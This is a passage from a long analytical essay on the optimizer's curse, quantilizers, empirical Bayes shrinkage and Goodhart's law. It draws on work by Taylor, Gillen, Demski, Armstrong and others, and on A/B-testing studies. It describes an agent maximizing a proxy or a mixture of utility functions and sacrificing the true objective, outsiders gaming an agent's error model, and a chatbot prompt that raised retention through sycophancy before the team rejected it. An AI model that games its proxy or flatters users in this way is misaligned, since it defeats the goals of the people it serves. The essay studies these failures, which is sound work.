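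Suppose a Bayesian expects exactly these hidden costs. Her posterior mean for each action is min(U, 8), so all the actions that score 8 or more are tied at the top. She is therefore indifferent between the 0.2-quantilizer's lottery and always taking the action that scores 9. If that action is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, always taking it gives up the guarantee, since its true value could be as low as −191. But her expected value is 8 either way, so her beliefs give her no reason to prefer the lottery. Icard describes the same situation in rock-paper-scissors, where someone who thinks her opponent is equally likely to play each move expects to do as well by always playing rock as by playing at random.

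This belief is also peculiar, because the expected costs must exactly cancel the advantage of every score above 8. If she expects every action to have the same hidden cost of 0.2, she should take the top score. If she expects the costs to rise faster than the scores near the top, she should take a more moderate score. An unusual prior therefore can't explain why a Bayesian would choose to quantilize, since the closest one only makes her indifferent.

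### Partial trust

Most designers are somewhere in between. They mostly believe their error model but suspect that it leaves something out. The following calculation for such a designer doesn't come from the literature, although it needs little more than Taylor's proof that quantilizers are optimal.

Suppose that with probability 1 − ε the posterior means are right. With probability ε, every action a also has an unmodelled cost c(a) ≥ 0, and the designer knows only that this cost averages at most k under D. As before, the worst case puts the whole cost on the action whose probability has increased the most relative to D. The designer can then be sure of an expected value of

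Σ S(a)m(a) − εk × max[S(a)/D(a)].

This is the quantilizer's problem with m in place of U and εk in place of k. The best strategy is therefore to quantilize on the posterior mean m, with a cutoff t that solves 𝔼_D[(m − t)₊] = εk. When ε = 1, the designer relies on the full bound k and has no confidence that m accounts for everything. As ε falls, the cutoff rises and the strategy randomizes over fewer actions.

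With finitely many actions, the lottery can shrink to a single one while ε is still above zero. Let the best action have probability p under D, and let its lead be the difference between its posterior mean and that of the second-best action. Suppose an agent that always takes the best action moves a small probability δ to the second. It loses δ × lead in expected value. But the largest ratio S(a)/D(a) falls by δ/p, which reduces the worst-case cost by εk × δ/p. Moving the probability is worthwhile only if the saving exceeds the loss, so always taking the best action is optimal exactly when

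lead ≥ εk/p.

Suppose the lead is 0.4, p = 0.01 and k = 0.1. If ε = 0.02, the right side is 0.2, which is less than the lead, so the agent should take the best action. If ε = 0.05, the right side is 0.5, and the agent should randomize. The two sides are equal at ε = 0.04.

Suppose that in the second case the runner-up also has a probability of 0.01 under D and all other actions are much worse. The agent should then flip a fair coin between the two. This lowers its expected value under the error model by 0.2 and halves the worst-case cost from 0.5 to 0.25, so the guarantee improves by 0.05. That is small compared with the 0.2 the agent gives up if the error model is right, so a designer near the boundary may reasonably choose not to randomize.

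The condition is easier to meet for actions that people often take. When ε = 0.05, an action with p = 0.2 needs a lead of only 0.025, while one with p = 0.001 needs a lead of 5. No lead is large enough if the action has zero probability under D. When the best action is unusual and the runner-up is common, the lottery usually picks the runner-up, because it chooses between them in proportion to their probabilities under D. For example, if p is 0.01 for the best action and 0.5 for the runner-up, and the lead is 0.1, the agent takes the runner-up 98% of the time.

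The number of options also matters, because it affects p. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally likely actions, the best posterior mean exceeds the second by only about 0.2 on average. With k = 0.1, the posterior maximizer's choice then passes the test only if ε is at most about 0.002, so the designer must be about 99.8% sure that the model leaves out no such cost. If ε = 0.05, the best strategy is to draw from roughly the top 2% of actions. This lowers the expected value under the model from 2.29 to about 1.7 but raises the guaranteed value from about −2.7 to about 1.45.

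When actions vary continuously, each exact action has p = 0, so a designer with any doubt should randomize at least a little. If posterior means are uniform between 0 and 10 and k = 0.2, the best q is 0.2 × √ε. A designer with ε = 0.01 should draw from the top 2%, and one with ε = 0.0001 from the top 0.2%. Drawing from the top 0.2% is close to posterior maximization in practice, and it gives up only about 0.01 on average compared with the top action.

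The closest precedent is an economics paper, *A Theory of Experimenters* (Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues, 2020). It examines why scientists assign treatments at random when a Bayesian could always find a deterministic assignment that she expects to be at least as informative. The experimenter in the paper maximizes a weighted average of her own expected utility and the worst expected utility among a set of other priors, which might belong to skeptical colleagues or represent her own doubts. This form of objective goes back to the statistician Peter Huber's work in 1964. The partial-trust calculation has the same form, with weights of 1 − ε and ε, but takes the worst case over hidden costs instead of priors.

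They likewise find that a deterministic experiment is generally best when the sample is small and the experimenter gives enough weight to her own beliefs, and that a randomized one is best when the sample is large and she cares enough about the skeptics. They also study experimenters who draw many random assignments and keep the one in which the treatment and control groups are most alike, which is best-of-n sampling with balance as the score. A moderate number of draws weakens the guarantee only slightly, but if the experimenter keeps drawing until the balance is perfect, the assignment is effectively deterministic and she loses much of the protection. They conclude that it is safer to aim for a fixed quantile of balance than for a fixed level. A quantilizer also aims for a fixed quantile.

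### Setting q from a generalization bound

To use the partial-trust rule, the designer needs values for ε and k. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this difficulty about quantilizers in general, asking how anyone could estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. It cautions that performance seems to improve as someone adjusts the setting, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

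Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposed deriving the setting from test data. His agent has a model that predicts a probability distribution for the true value of each policy, where a policy is a complete plan for how to act. The designer tests the model on policies drawn from the base distribution whose true values she knows. She averages the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the density the model assigned to the true value and is large when the model was confidently wrong. She then uses standard results in learning theory to convert this average into a generalization bound B, an upper limit on the average loss over the whole base distribution.

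Selection can increase the average loss, but only by a factor of at most 1/q if no policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, for the same reason that hidden cost is bounded. (Log loss can be negative, so Gillen first adds a constant.) The agent then considers every assignment of true values compatible with this larger loss and picks the distribution over policies with the highest worst-case average value. A smaller q raises the predicted value but also allows larger prediction errors, so B determines the best q and the designer doesn't have to guess it.

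The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes the best distribution also leaves out the policies with the highest predicted values. This happens because a shortfall adds more to the log loss when the model's predictive uncertainty is low. If the predictions are roughly normal and a policy turns out 0.2 worse than predicted, the loss rises by 8 if the predicted standard deviation was 0.05, but only by 0.5 if it was 0.2. In the worst case, the shortfalls therefore go mainly to policies with uncertain predictions, and if those policies also have the highest predictions, the agent avoids them. Under the partial-trust rule, the unmodelled cost does not depend on the model's predictive uncertainty, so the agent always keeps the action with the highest m.

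A designer can measure Gillen's bound, whereas ε is her judgment about what she may have overlooked. But to measure it she needs policies whose true values she can find out, and enough of them to make the bound tight. Without held-out data, theoretical bounds can be very loose. Gillen mentions one that limits the error of a classifier of handwritten digits to about 16%, when its actual error is about 1.8%. In his own small examples, he invents a bound more than ten times the actual loss. A loose bound is still valid, but it gives up value by making q larger than necessary.

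One commenter on the proposal objected that almost any method of limiting an optimizer is optimal for some worst-case problem. A proof of optimality therefore gives little reason to use a method until someone shows that the problem is the right one to solve.

### Whether the worst case should decide

This objection also applies to the partial-trust rule and to ordinary quantilizers. All of them use maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst case. A person who judged every action by its worst possible outcome would never get into a car, and decision theorists disagree about when anyone should follow maximin. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) models decision makers who judge an action by some quantile of its possible outcomes, such as the median. Maximin is the extreme case that uses only the lowest outcome. This model is unrelated to quantilization, which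 draws from the top fraction of a distribution.

A quantilizer is less extreme than that, because D and k limit how bad the worst case can be. It averages over its own draw and considers only hidden costs consistent with the average-cost bound. Within those limits, it still guards against the least favorable arrangement of costs, even without evidence that costs are arranged that way. A Bayesian would say that a designer who knows D and k also knows something about which arrangements are likely and should put that into a prior. Icard answers that people must sometimes decide before they can work out a sensible prior, and that the founders of Bayesian decision theory admitted this. I find no fault with either point, and both can be true of the same designer at different stages of her work.

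Aversion to unknown probabilities isn't necessarily a reason to randomize either. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, model a decision maker who dislikes unknown probabilities and also dislikes facing more of them. She avoids randomizing before the uncertainty resolves, because a lottery exposes her to the unknowns of every option in it without hedging against them. A quantilizer's lottery does hedge when the average-cost bound holds, since the more hidden cost one action has, the less the others can have. But if the designer doubts the bound, the top actions could all have high hidden costs, and drawing among them would protect her little.

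Gillen later wrote that he wasn't happy with the usual justification for planning around the worst case. It seemed to him that always taking the action at the 99th percentile should be fine under slightly different assumptions, such as known distributions for the true values and for heavy-tailed errors. He added that the best percentile is then sometimes quite sensitive to small mistakes about those distributions, particularly the one for true values.

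## Learning an error model from past decisions

The examples so far gave the prior and the error sizes that a posterior maximizer needs. A decision maker who has scored many similar options can often estimate the prior from those scores, a method called empirical Bayes.

### Estimating a prior from many scores

Suppose a company has tested eight changes to its website and measured how many extra orders each one brings per thousand visitors. Four of the tests were large, and their results have a standard error of 1. The other four were small, with a standard error of 3. The company assumes that the true effects come from one normal distribution, with an unknown mean μ and standard deviation τ. It then takes four steps:

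1. It averages the scores, which are 9, 7, 5, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1. The average, 4, is its estimate of μ.
2. It computes the variance of the scores, which is 8.
3. It subtracts the average error variance, (1² + 3²)/2 = 5. The remainder, 3, is its estimate of τ². (If the remainder were negative, the company would use zero.)
4. It shrinks each score toward 4 with the normal formula. A large test keeps 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 of its departure from the average, and a small test keeps 3/(3 + 9) = 1/4.

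| Change | Score | Standard error | Fraction accepted | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 5.25 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 3/4 | 6.25 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 3/4 | 4.75 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 1/4 | 3.75 |
| E and F | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 3.25 |
| G and H | 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 3.25 |

The company should pick B, although A scored higher.

Eight scores give only a rough estimate of τ², with a standard error of about 4, so the true value could easily be close to 0 or as high as 10. This uncertainty hardly affects the choice, since B stays ahead of A for any τ² between 0 and 11, but the forecast for B rises from 4 to 6.75 over that range. An error in μ could more easily change the choice, because three quarters of A's estimate comes from the average and only one quarter of B's does. If μ were above 6, A would be the better pick.

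Empirical Bayes treats the estimates of μ and τ as if they were exact. A full hierarchical model gives μ and τ priors and averages over the values that fit the data. Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* describes such a model for a decision tree in which chance first determines the situation, and the decision maker then picks one of two options. If she averages the winning estimates over all the situations, she overstates the value of the tree. Gelman sees the same principle in these many two-way choices and in Smith and Winkler's single choice among many options. Both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, so in both, the estimate for one option also draws on the results of the others.

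Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, applied empirical Bayes to the choice of prompts for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In each of eight rounds, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new system prompts, the standing instructions the chatbot follows. The company tried up to three of them on random groups of users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the one with the largest measured increase in the share of users who came back the next day, provided it passed checks for safety and flattery. Seven rounds produced a winner, and their measured gains compound to 29.4%.

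The team then fitted a normal prior to all 19 prompts it had tested, including the losers. A prior fitted only to winners would have had too high a mean. The prior had a mean gain of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The average standard error was larger, at 3.05%, so the correction was large. The biggest measured gain shrank from 6.53% to 2.53%, and the second biggest, from a very noisy test, shrank from 5.91% to 1.63%. The corrected total was 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

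That total depends heavily on the prior mean. With a mean of zero and the same spread, the formula would give about 7.7%. Nineteen noisy tests can't rule out a mean of zero, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the interval leaves out this uncertainty. Their second estimate of the total, 11.1%, comes from simulating the selection process with the same fitted prior, so it doesn't test that prior. Next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but the team doesn't count this as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

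### Telling true value from error

The website company could subtract 5 from 8 only because it knew the standard errors. Without them, the eight scores are consistent with any split of the variance between real differences and error. Every score might be exactly right, or all eight changes might be equally good and the scores differ only by luck. Scoring more changes would give a better estimate of the total variance, but it wouldn't show how much of that variance comes from error.

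A randomized test provides the missing information because each visitor is a separate measurement of the same change. The variation among visitors shows how far their average is likely to be off. Scoring every option twice also works if the errors in the two scores are independent. The covariance between first and second scores is then τ², because they share only the true value.

Scoring an option repeatedly doesn't remove an error that stays the same each time. Suppose a score is V + B + ε, where V is the option's true value, B is a persistent error and ε is fresh noise. Let the three be independent, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. The covariance between two scores of the same option is then 3, so an analyst who mistakes it for τ², the variance of V, will keep three quarters of each score's departure from the mean when she should keep one quarter. If she averages a thousand scores for each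 option, the fresh noise almost disappears and she will keep nearly the whole departure when she should keep a third. The extra scores give her a more precise estimate of V + B but don't help her separate V from B.

Ash's retention figures have this problem. Zhu and colleagues write that retention is a convenient proxy, while the outcomes they care about, such as changes in symptoms, are costly to measure and slow to appear. Shrinkage corrects for chance differences in who came back the next day, but not for a prompt that brings users back by flattering them, because that effect would recur in every repeat of the test. In the fourth round, one candidate had an acceptable retention result, but 13.78% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the prompt then in use. The team had measured sycophancy separately, so it rejected the candidate.

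The best remedy is data on outcomes. If the decision maker eventually learns the true values of past options, she can fit a line predicting true value from score, and the slope is the fraction to keep. In the example with the persistent error, the slope for single scores would be one quarter. Knowing the outcomes of only the options she chose does not bias the slope if she chose on the score alone and the relationship is linear. In Senn's drug-screening simulation, the slope was nearly the same for winners as for compounds picked at random. But if she also relied on good hunches, the low-scoring options she chose would be better than most options with such scores, and the fitted line would be too flat.

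Average past disappointment is less useful because it depends on how many projects the firm chose from. Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. If the firm has always picked the best of three projects, its picks will have fallen short of their scores by 0.60 on average. If it starts picking the best of 1,000, the average shortfall rises to 2.29, and subtracting 0.60 from the scores leaves most of it uncorrected. Halving the distance between the score and the prior mean is right in both cases, as long as the same error model holds for the higher scores.

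### What a wrong prior costs

The website example suggested that a rough prior can be good enough for choosing options even if it is too rough for forecasting their values. Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, prove a general version. A decision maker picks a fixed share of many options, say the top tenth, whose scores have normal errors of known and varying size. Her regret is the expected value she loses compared with someone who knows the true prior. If her estimate of the prior is off by r, her regret is of order r². With a prior from a simple family such as the normal distributions, r shrinks like 1/√n as the number of options n grows, so regret shrinks like 1/n.

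Regret shrinks faster because a slightly wrong prior misplaces only the few options close to the cutoff. Each mistake also loses little, because the option she took is almost as good as the one she should have taken. The number of mistakes and the average loss from each are both proportional to r, so regret, which is their product, is proportional to r².

The advantage depends on knowing the rough shape of the prior. If she assumes only that the true values are bounded and have a smooth density, even the best estimator improves very slowly. For a density with two bounded derivatives, r shrinks like 1/log n. Increasing the number of options from 1,000 to a million then reduces the bound on regret by a factor of four, compared with a factor of 1,000 for a simple family.

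Coey and Hung tested the method with data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments on headlines and images between 2013 and 2015. They kept 4,677 experiments with enough readers and fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the effects on click rates. They treated this mixture as the true prior, simulated new experiments from it, and selected the top tenth by several methods. When the method used the right family of priors, regret fell roughly as the theorem predicts. With 1,000 experiments, regret per experiment considered could be as low as a ten-thousandth of the noise's standard deviation. A single normal prior, whose tails were too thin for these data, did better than uncorrected scores, but its regret did not approach zero as the number of experiments grew.

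These results are encouraging for someone who selects hundreds of experiments, but they are weaker evidence about an agent that takes the single best option out of thousands. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and such a choice depends on the far tail of the prior, where data are scarce. The simulation also drew its true values from a distribution that the best-performing method could represent.

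A wrong prior harms forecasts more than choices. In simulations for a longer 2026 version of their paper on Meta's experiments, Mudd and colleagues compared uncorrected estimates with ordinary shrinkage, which uses one prior for all experiments. They looked at experiments that had passed a significance test. With the right prior, ordinary shrinkage worked best and removed the selection bias. They then raised the true mean but kept the prior mean at zero. The shrunken estimates got worse because good experiments were pulled toward a value that was too low, while the uncorrected estimates got better because fewer experiments passed by luck. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction.

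A third problem arose when experiments had to do well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. If the true effects on the two measures are correlated, passing the second test is evidence that the first effect is real. Ordinary shrinkage doesn't use this evidence, so it pulls the estimates down too far.

The team's hybrid method adjusts the prior spread for each experiment. With a prior mean of zero, it replaces τ² by (U² + τ²)/4, so a score far from zero gets a wide prior and keeps most of its value. If τ and the standard error are both 1, the two methods give these estimates:

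| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Hybrid shrinkage had smaller errors than the uncorrected estimates in all three situations where the model was wrong. It did worse than ordinary shrinkage when the prior was right or nearly right.

Meta had also run 167 real experiments twice, with new participants the second time. The average error in predicting the second result, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the uncorrected estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage (12% lower) and 1.012 for the hybrid method (21% lower). Noise in the second results inflates all three figures, so the reductions in error about the true effects are probably larger. Mudd and colleagues add in the shorter 2025 version that the 90% intervals from all three methods contained the second result 91% or 92% of the time, so even the uncorrected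 intervals were reliable on these data.

The hybrid rule shrinks extreme scores least, which is reasonable at Meta. Each experiment averages over hundreds of units, so the errors are close to normal, and a very large result probably reflects a large effect. The rule would work badly if the errors had heavy tails. In the earlier example where 1% of actions had very noisy scores, an action that scored 20 had a posterior mean of 0.20. The hybrid rule, applied with the usual error size of 1, would value it at about 19.8.

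### A forecast, a maximum or a choice

The best correction also depends on what the decision maker wants to estimate. Suppose the winning treatment scored 12 and is really worth 7, while the best treatment available is worth 10. The score is 5 too high as a forecast of the winner's value and 2 too high as an estimate of the best value available. The difference, 3, is the regret from picking the wrong treatment. *Valuing Winners* shows that the first error always equals the second plus the regret, so no single number can be right for both purposes unless the winner really is the best treatment.

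The paper compares corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 people. One correction, cross-fitting, picks the winner on one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. It gave the least biased forecasts for the winner when the treatments were equal or moderately different. For estimating the maximum, a correction based on resampling the data had less bias when the difference was small or moderate. When the difference was large, the uncorrected score was good enough for both purposes.

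The uncorrected scores also had the lowest regret. Splitting the data increases regret because the decision maker then chooses with less information. If two treatments differ by 0.2 standard deviations and each has 50 people, the paper's formula gives a 16% chance of picking the worse one. With 25 people each, the chance is 24%.

A second set of simulations imitated Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with 5,700 visitors divided equally among two to ten versions of a page, most of which had no effect. Empirical Bayes had the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions, and resampling overtook it as the number grew. The paper still cautions against relying on empirical Bayes when there are few options, because the estimate of the prior spread is then very noisy. Shrinkage toward the group average can also undervalue an option that is far better than the rest.

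Uncorrected scores had the lowest regret in the Optimizely simulations, but in the Upworthy simulations their regret never vanished. The difference comes from the sizes of the errors. Every version in the Optimizely simulations had the same number of visitors, so shrinkage was unlikely to change the ranking much. The Upworthy experiments varied in size, so their errors did too.

### Charities and the limits of the record

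Gelman's post discusses "The best cause will disappoint you", an essay by the pseudonymous writer titotal, which explains the optimizer's curse to people choosing among charitable causes. Charity evaluators face the same kind of problem as the website company. They estimate the cost-effectiveness of many programs, some with much more noise than others, and recommend those with the highest estimates. But they seldom find out how much good a program did, so they have little data for estimating the size of their errors.

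Suppose an evaluator learns the true value of five programs picked at random, and her errors on them had a standard deviation of 1. Even if her errors are normally distributed and she knows true values have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of her errors runs from 0.6 to 2.9. The right fraction to keep when shrinking an estimate could then be anything from 74% to 11%. With fifty known outcomes, the range would be 59% to 39%.

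A second analyst may not help, because if both analysts use the same assumption about how long a program's benefits last, their estimates will agree and share any error in it. An evaluator must also decide which programs belong in one group. She could fit a prior to health programs that researchers have studied in randomized trials and use it for other health programs. It's much less clear that she should use it for research on existential risk, which was the hard case for Karnofsky. She has no outcomes there, so her choice of comparison group largely determines the answer.

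The experiments on websites and chatbots were better suited to empirical Bayes, and a designer who wants to rely on it elsewhere should look for the same conditions:

- **Comparable options.** Past and present options should come from much the same source, as successive headlines or prompts do, and the record must include the losers.
- **Measured noise.** Random assignment gave each test its own standard error. Without it, a designer needs independent repeats.
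- **Outcomes seen later.** Meta could check its forecasts against a second run. That check used the same metric, so it covered sampling noise and not the gap between the metric and what the company ultimately wanted. The Upworthy study had only simulated outcomes.
- **Choices within the observed range.** The fitted prior describes options like those already tested, and an agent that searches for unusual plans will leave that range.

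## When no credible error model exists

A designer with no comparable past options and no outcomes to check can still write down an error model by picking a prior that seems reasonable. The agent can compute posterior means from this prior as easily as from a good one. In 2019, AI alignment researchers Stuart Armstrong and Abram Demski disagreed about how much this achieves.

Armstrong had argued that a designer should give an AI a probability distribution over the utility functions (rules that assign a value to every outcome) that might describe what she wants, rather than a single objective. He wrote that no Goodhart problem remains if she accounts properly for all her uncertainty. Demski (2019) disagreed in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and withdrew his own earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart.

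### Hypotheses that lose the vote

Suppose every utility function in the distribution is roughly right but wrong somewhere. Their weighted average is then also roughly right but wrong somewhere. If hard optimization breaks each of them, Demski asks why it wouldn't break the average too. The average may be closer to the truth and tolerate more optimization, but he regards that as a difference of degree.

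Uncertainty gives the agent some reason to hedge, but not much. Suppose ten utility functions are equally plausible. All ten rate plan A at 7. Nine of them rate plan B at 10, and the tenth rates it at 0. Plan B has the higher average, 9 against 7, so the agent chooses it. If the tenth function is correct, the agent gets 0 instead of 7, even though that function was among its hypotheses.

An agent that maximizes a weighted average of candidate functions may sacrifice the true one unless it has more than half of the weight. Suppose every function is scaled from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. Cutting the true function's value from 1 to 0 lowers the average by w, while gains in the other functions can raise it by at most 1 − w. If w is below one half, the average may still rise. Demski adds that this is a worst case, because functions that all seem plausible should agree on a lot.

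Armstrong replied that the calculation assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources, but people may lose most of what they care about if any one of several key things is missing. If the designer builds this into the candidate functions, so that each depends mostly on whichever feature is in shortest supply, the agent has a strong reason to keep every feature at a decent level. Demski agreed that the agent needs some further assumption, but preferred to look for one in how it learns the candidates. The candidates all have to fit the same human feedback, which makes it harder to satisfy some while completely failing others, but he didn't think this was quite enough.

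He also pointed out that an agent could multiply utility functions together instead of averaging them, using each weight as an exponent. Plan B would then score 0 and plan A would score 7. But if the tenth function rates plan B at 1 instead of 0, the product is 10^0.9, or about 7.9, and plan B scores higher again. The result depends on where each function's zero is set, which ordinary expected utility theory treats as arbitrary.

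Another participant in the discussion thought the agent would ask its overseer about plan B, because the ten functions assign it very different values and an answer would be worth a lot. Demski replied that there is a limit to what the agent will give up for answers, and that the remaining hypotheses may eventually differ only in ways that no available evidence can settle. The agent then optimizes whatever mixture is left. He expects it to end up with unfamiliar plans, because there are more of them and their values vary most across the hypotheses, so some will have extremely high averages.

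### Calibration without a true hypothesis

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that a posterior maximizer is sure to avoid disappointment on average only if the true values come from its prior. Few people would claim this of their prior. They more often assume realizability, which requires only that one of the agent's hypotheses be true. An agent without a true hypothesis may never learn to make good forecasts. Suppose it believes that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about eight, so the agent favors one false hypothesis over the other by odds of 3⁸, or more than 6,000, to one. Further flips may reverse its opinion, but its forecast will never settle at 50%.

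Demski therefore puts more trust in learning methods that guarantee calibration directly. Suppose actions with an expected value above 0.99 keep turning out to be worth 0.5. A calibrated learner would learn to lower its estimates for such actions, whatever caused the error, and the actions it then ranks highest might have expected values around 0.989. A Bayesian agent makes this correction only if one of its hypotheses implies it. But a calibrated learner needs to have seen many such cases, so it offers little protection against extremal Goodhart, where the agent encounters values it has rarely or never seen.

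Demski accepts that maximizing the posterior mean is clearly right if the true utility function is actually drawn from the agent's distribution, or if that distribution exactly represents the designer's own uncertainty. He thinks neither condition is realistic for a program that someone has to write, because the program is a small part of the world it describes.

Armstrong accepted that his approach needs realizability and tried to guarantee it by defining the correct utility function as whatever a specified procedure derives from observations of a person, given some assumptions about how behavior reveals values. The correct function is then automatically in the set, provided the set is enormous. He also argued that the agent needn't foresee every future problem, as long as it has standards for recognizing problems when they arise. Demski doubted that anyone could use such a large set in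 practice, and he suspected that humans don't exactly have a utility function for the procedure to find.

Armstrong's second point seems more useful for a designer, but it replaces a fixed error model with one that someone keeps correcting, and the agent has to leave time for those corrections.

### Errors that respond to the agent

If other people can influence the errors, an accurate error model can stop being accurate because the agent relies on it.

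In the earlier example, 1% of actions have very noisy scores, and a correctly specified agent prefers a score of about 4.3. Suppose outsiders learn which score the agent prefers and submit actions that are worth 0 but score between 4.2 and 4.4. Even if only one action in a thousand is fake, fakes will make up about 62% of the actions in that range, and so about 62% of the agent's picks there. The agent's expected true value falls from 1.9 to about 0.7. A 0.1-quantilizer picks a fake only 1% of the time, so its expected true value stays at about 1.2.

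The quantilizer does well here because the fakes are a small share of D. If D consists of whatever people submit, outsiders can send more fakes, and once fakes make up a tenth of all submissions, they can fill the whole top tenth. Outsiders would find it harder to add many fakes to a D drawn from the records of trusted operators.

Demski argues that, because of adversaries, a solution to Goodhart's law may need mixed strategies, which choose at random with fixed probabilities, and he mentions quantilization as one. He grants the objection that a Bayesian can model the adversary, since game theory is more or less part of Bayesian reasoning. In the example, the agent would have to predict that outsiders will imitate whatever it prefers, and then choose so that they have little to gain. That takes a good model of what the outsiders can do and want, which a designer without a credible error model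 is unlikely to have.

The adversary can be a person, a program or a world model. A system that searches through a rich set of programs or world models may find one that pursues its own goal.

### Errors in the posterior itself

The AI Safety Camp team that plotted expected true value against score also studied agents that have only an approximate posterior. Let m(a) be the mean value of action a under the ideal posterior, which uses all the available information correctly, and let m̃(a) be the mean that the agent actually calculates. An agent that takes the action with the highest m̃ tends to take one for which the error, m̃(a) − m(a), is positive. This is the optimizer's curse again, with m in place of the true value and m̃ in place of the score.

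The designer could put a further distribution over the possible errors in m̃ and correct for those, but she would have to approximate that distribution too, which creates the same problem at a third level. The team doubted that extra levels help. If the agent's first posterior already reflects everything it knows, a correction based on the same knowledge adds nothing. If the correction does help, the agent should have computed a better posterior in the first place.

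The first correction is still useful, because an approximate posterior can remove nine tenths of the curse when its errors are small everywhere. Suppose 1,000 actions all have the same ideal posterior mean, and the errors in m̃ are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner's m̃ is then too high by 0.32 on average. With raw scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's score would be too high by 3.24 on average.

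An approximate posterior removes much less of the Goodhart effect when the errors are concentrated in a few actions. One team simulated a set of safe actions with informative scores and unsafe actions with almost uninformative ones. The approximate posterior was good for the safe actions, but the unsafe ones still produced a Goodhart effect. The team's best guess was that a prior must contain everything the designer knows about where the proxy might fail, including rules like "don't kill people". They remained confused about what conditions a correct prior must satisfy.

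### One wrong number

The harm from a bad error model depends on what the model gets wrong. Suppose that, in the same example with rare large errors, the agent puts their frequency at 0.1% instead of 1% but has everything else right.

If it has enough actions to choose from, it takes one with a score near 5.1. Its model gives a 7.6% chance that this score contains a large error, so it expects a true value of 2.36. The real chance is 45%, and the real expected value is 1.41. That is almost a full point below its forecast and about half a point below the 1.90 it could have had without the mistake. It still does better than a 0.1-quantilizer, which gets 1.2.

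Now suppose that the actions with large errors are also disastrous. Their scores have the same distribution as before, but each is worth −100. The agent that was wrong only about a frequency is now also wrong about the harm, and it still chooses an action with a score near 5.1.

| Rule | Score of the action it takes | Chance that the action is disastrous | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior maximizer with the right model | about 2.2 | 0.5% | 0.63 |
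| Random draw from D | any | 1% | −1 |
| Posterior maximizer that knows the harm but puts its frequency at 0.1% | about 3.5 | 2.8% | −1.1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | above 1.84 | 4.3% | −3.1 |
| Posterior maximizer that knows the frequency but not the harm | about 4.3 | 12% | −9.8 |
| Posterior maximizer that is wrong about both | about 5.1 | 45% | −44 |
| Proxy maximizer with very many actions | the highest | nearly 100% | nearly −100 |

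Only the agent with the right model gets a positive value. It does so by choosing much lower scores than before, because a disaster is so bad that even a 1% chance of one outweighs the gain from a higher score. The quantilizer can't do this, because it always draws from the top scores.

The agent whose model includes the harm does about as well as a random draw from D, although its model predicted 1.46. This is surprisingly good, given that its estimate of how often the score is badly wrong is off by a factor of ten. Leaving out the harm is a worse mistake than misjudging its frequency. A designer who has time to check only one part of her model should probably find out what happens when the score is badly wrong, rather than how often that happens.

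The 0.1-quantilizer loses three times as much as D, and its limit would have allowed the chance of disaster to rise to 10%. But q = 0.1 is a poor choice here. Counting only overstatements, k is about 1.4, with 1 from the disasters and 0.4 from ordinary noise. The best guarantee then comes from q ≈ 0.8, where the agent gets about −0.44.

A designer who shared the worst agent's mistaken beliefs would calculate a k of only 0.4. She would choose q ≈ 0.4 and think she had a guarantee of 0.36, but she would actually get about −0.54. Although the guarantee fails, she loses only about a tenth of a point compared with the designer who knew k. A posterior maximizer with the same beliefs loses more than 44 points. This comparison is the strongest argument for quantilization in the example. However, every quantilizer here has a negative expected value, so doing nothing would be better if that is an option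 worth 0.

### Forcing deep uncertainty into a prior

That example had a right answer, but Chris Smith's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) considers cases where people may have no good basis for any particular number. Smith had worked at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the main person responsible for its cost-effectiveness models. He argues that the data for a Bayesian correction often don't exist, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. He uses "wrong-way reduction" to mean replacing a messy problem with a tidy formula that causes more trouble than it removes.

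One of his examples is treating people for light infections with certain intestinal worms, which seldom cause obvious symptoms. The case for high expected value extrapolates from an unusual study in a place with much heavier infections and other kinds of worms. Analysts apply discounts and probabilities to account for these differences, but he doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He would instead favor programs that look good under several different models, gather more information, and be suspicious of a program that looks good under only one.

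One commenter answered Smith in detail, arguing that anyone can specify a prior and that a prior that is hard to defend is also hard to attack. A Bayesian can also show how shaky a probability is by saying how easily new evidence would change it. The commenter added that Smith's advice to use several models has no special connection with the optimizer's curse, since it would be just as good for someone evaluating projects picked at random. Counting models also creates a similar curse, because the project that the most models favor will tend to be one that got lucky in the count.

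The last point is right, and people who distrust formulas often overlook it. Smith more or less replied that when uncertainty is large and the evaluator is optimizing, it is worth devoting more resources to a second model than it would be otherwise. He also pointed to venture capitalists, who make very uncertain, high-stakes bets and seldom use explicit Bayesian calculations. The commenter, who had interned at a small venture firm, answered that investors use numbers all the time, only more crudely.

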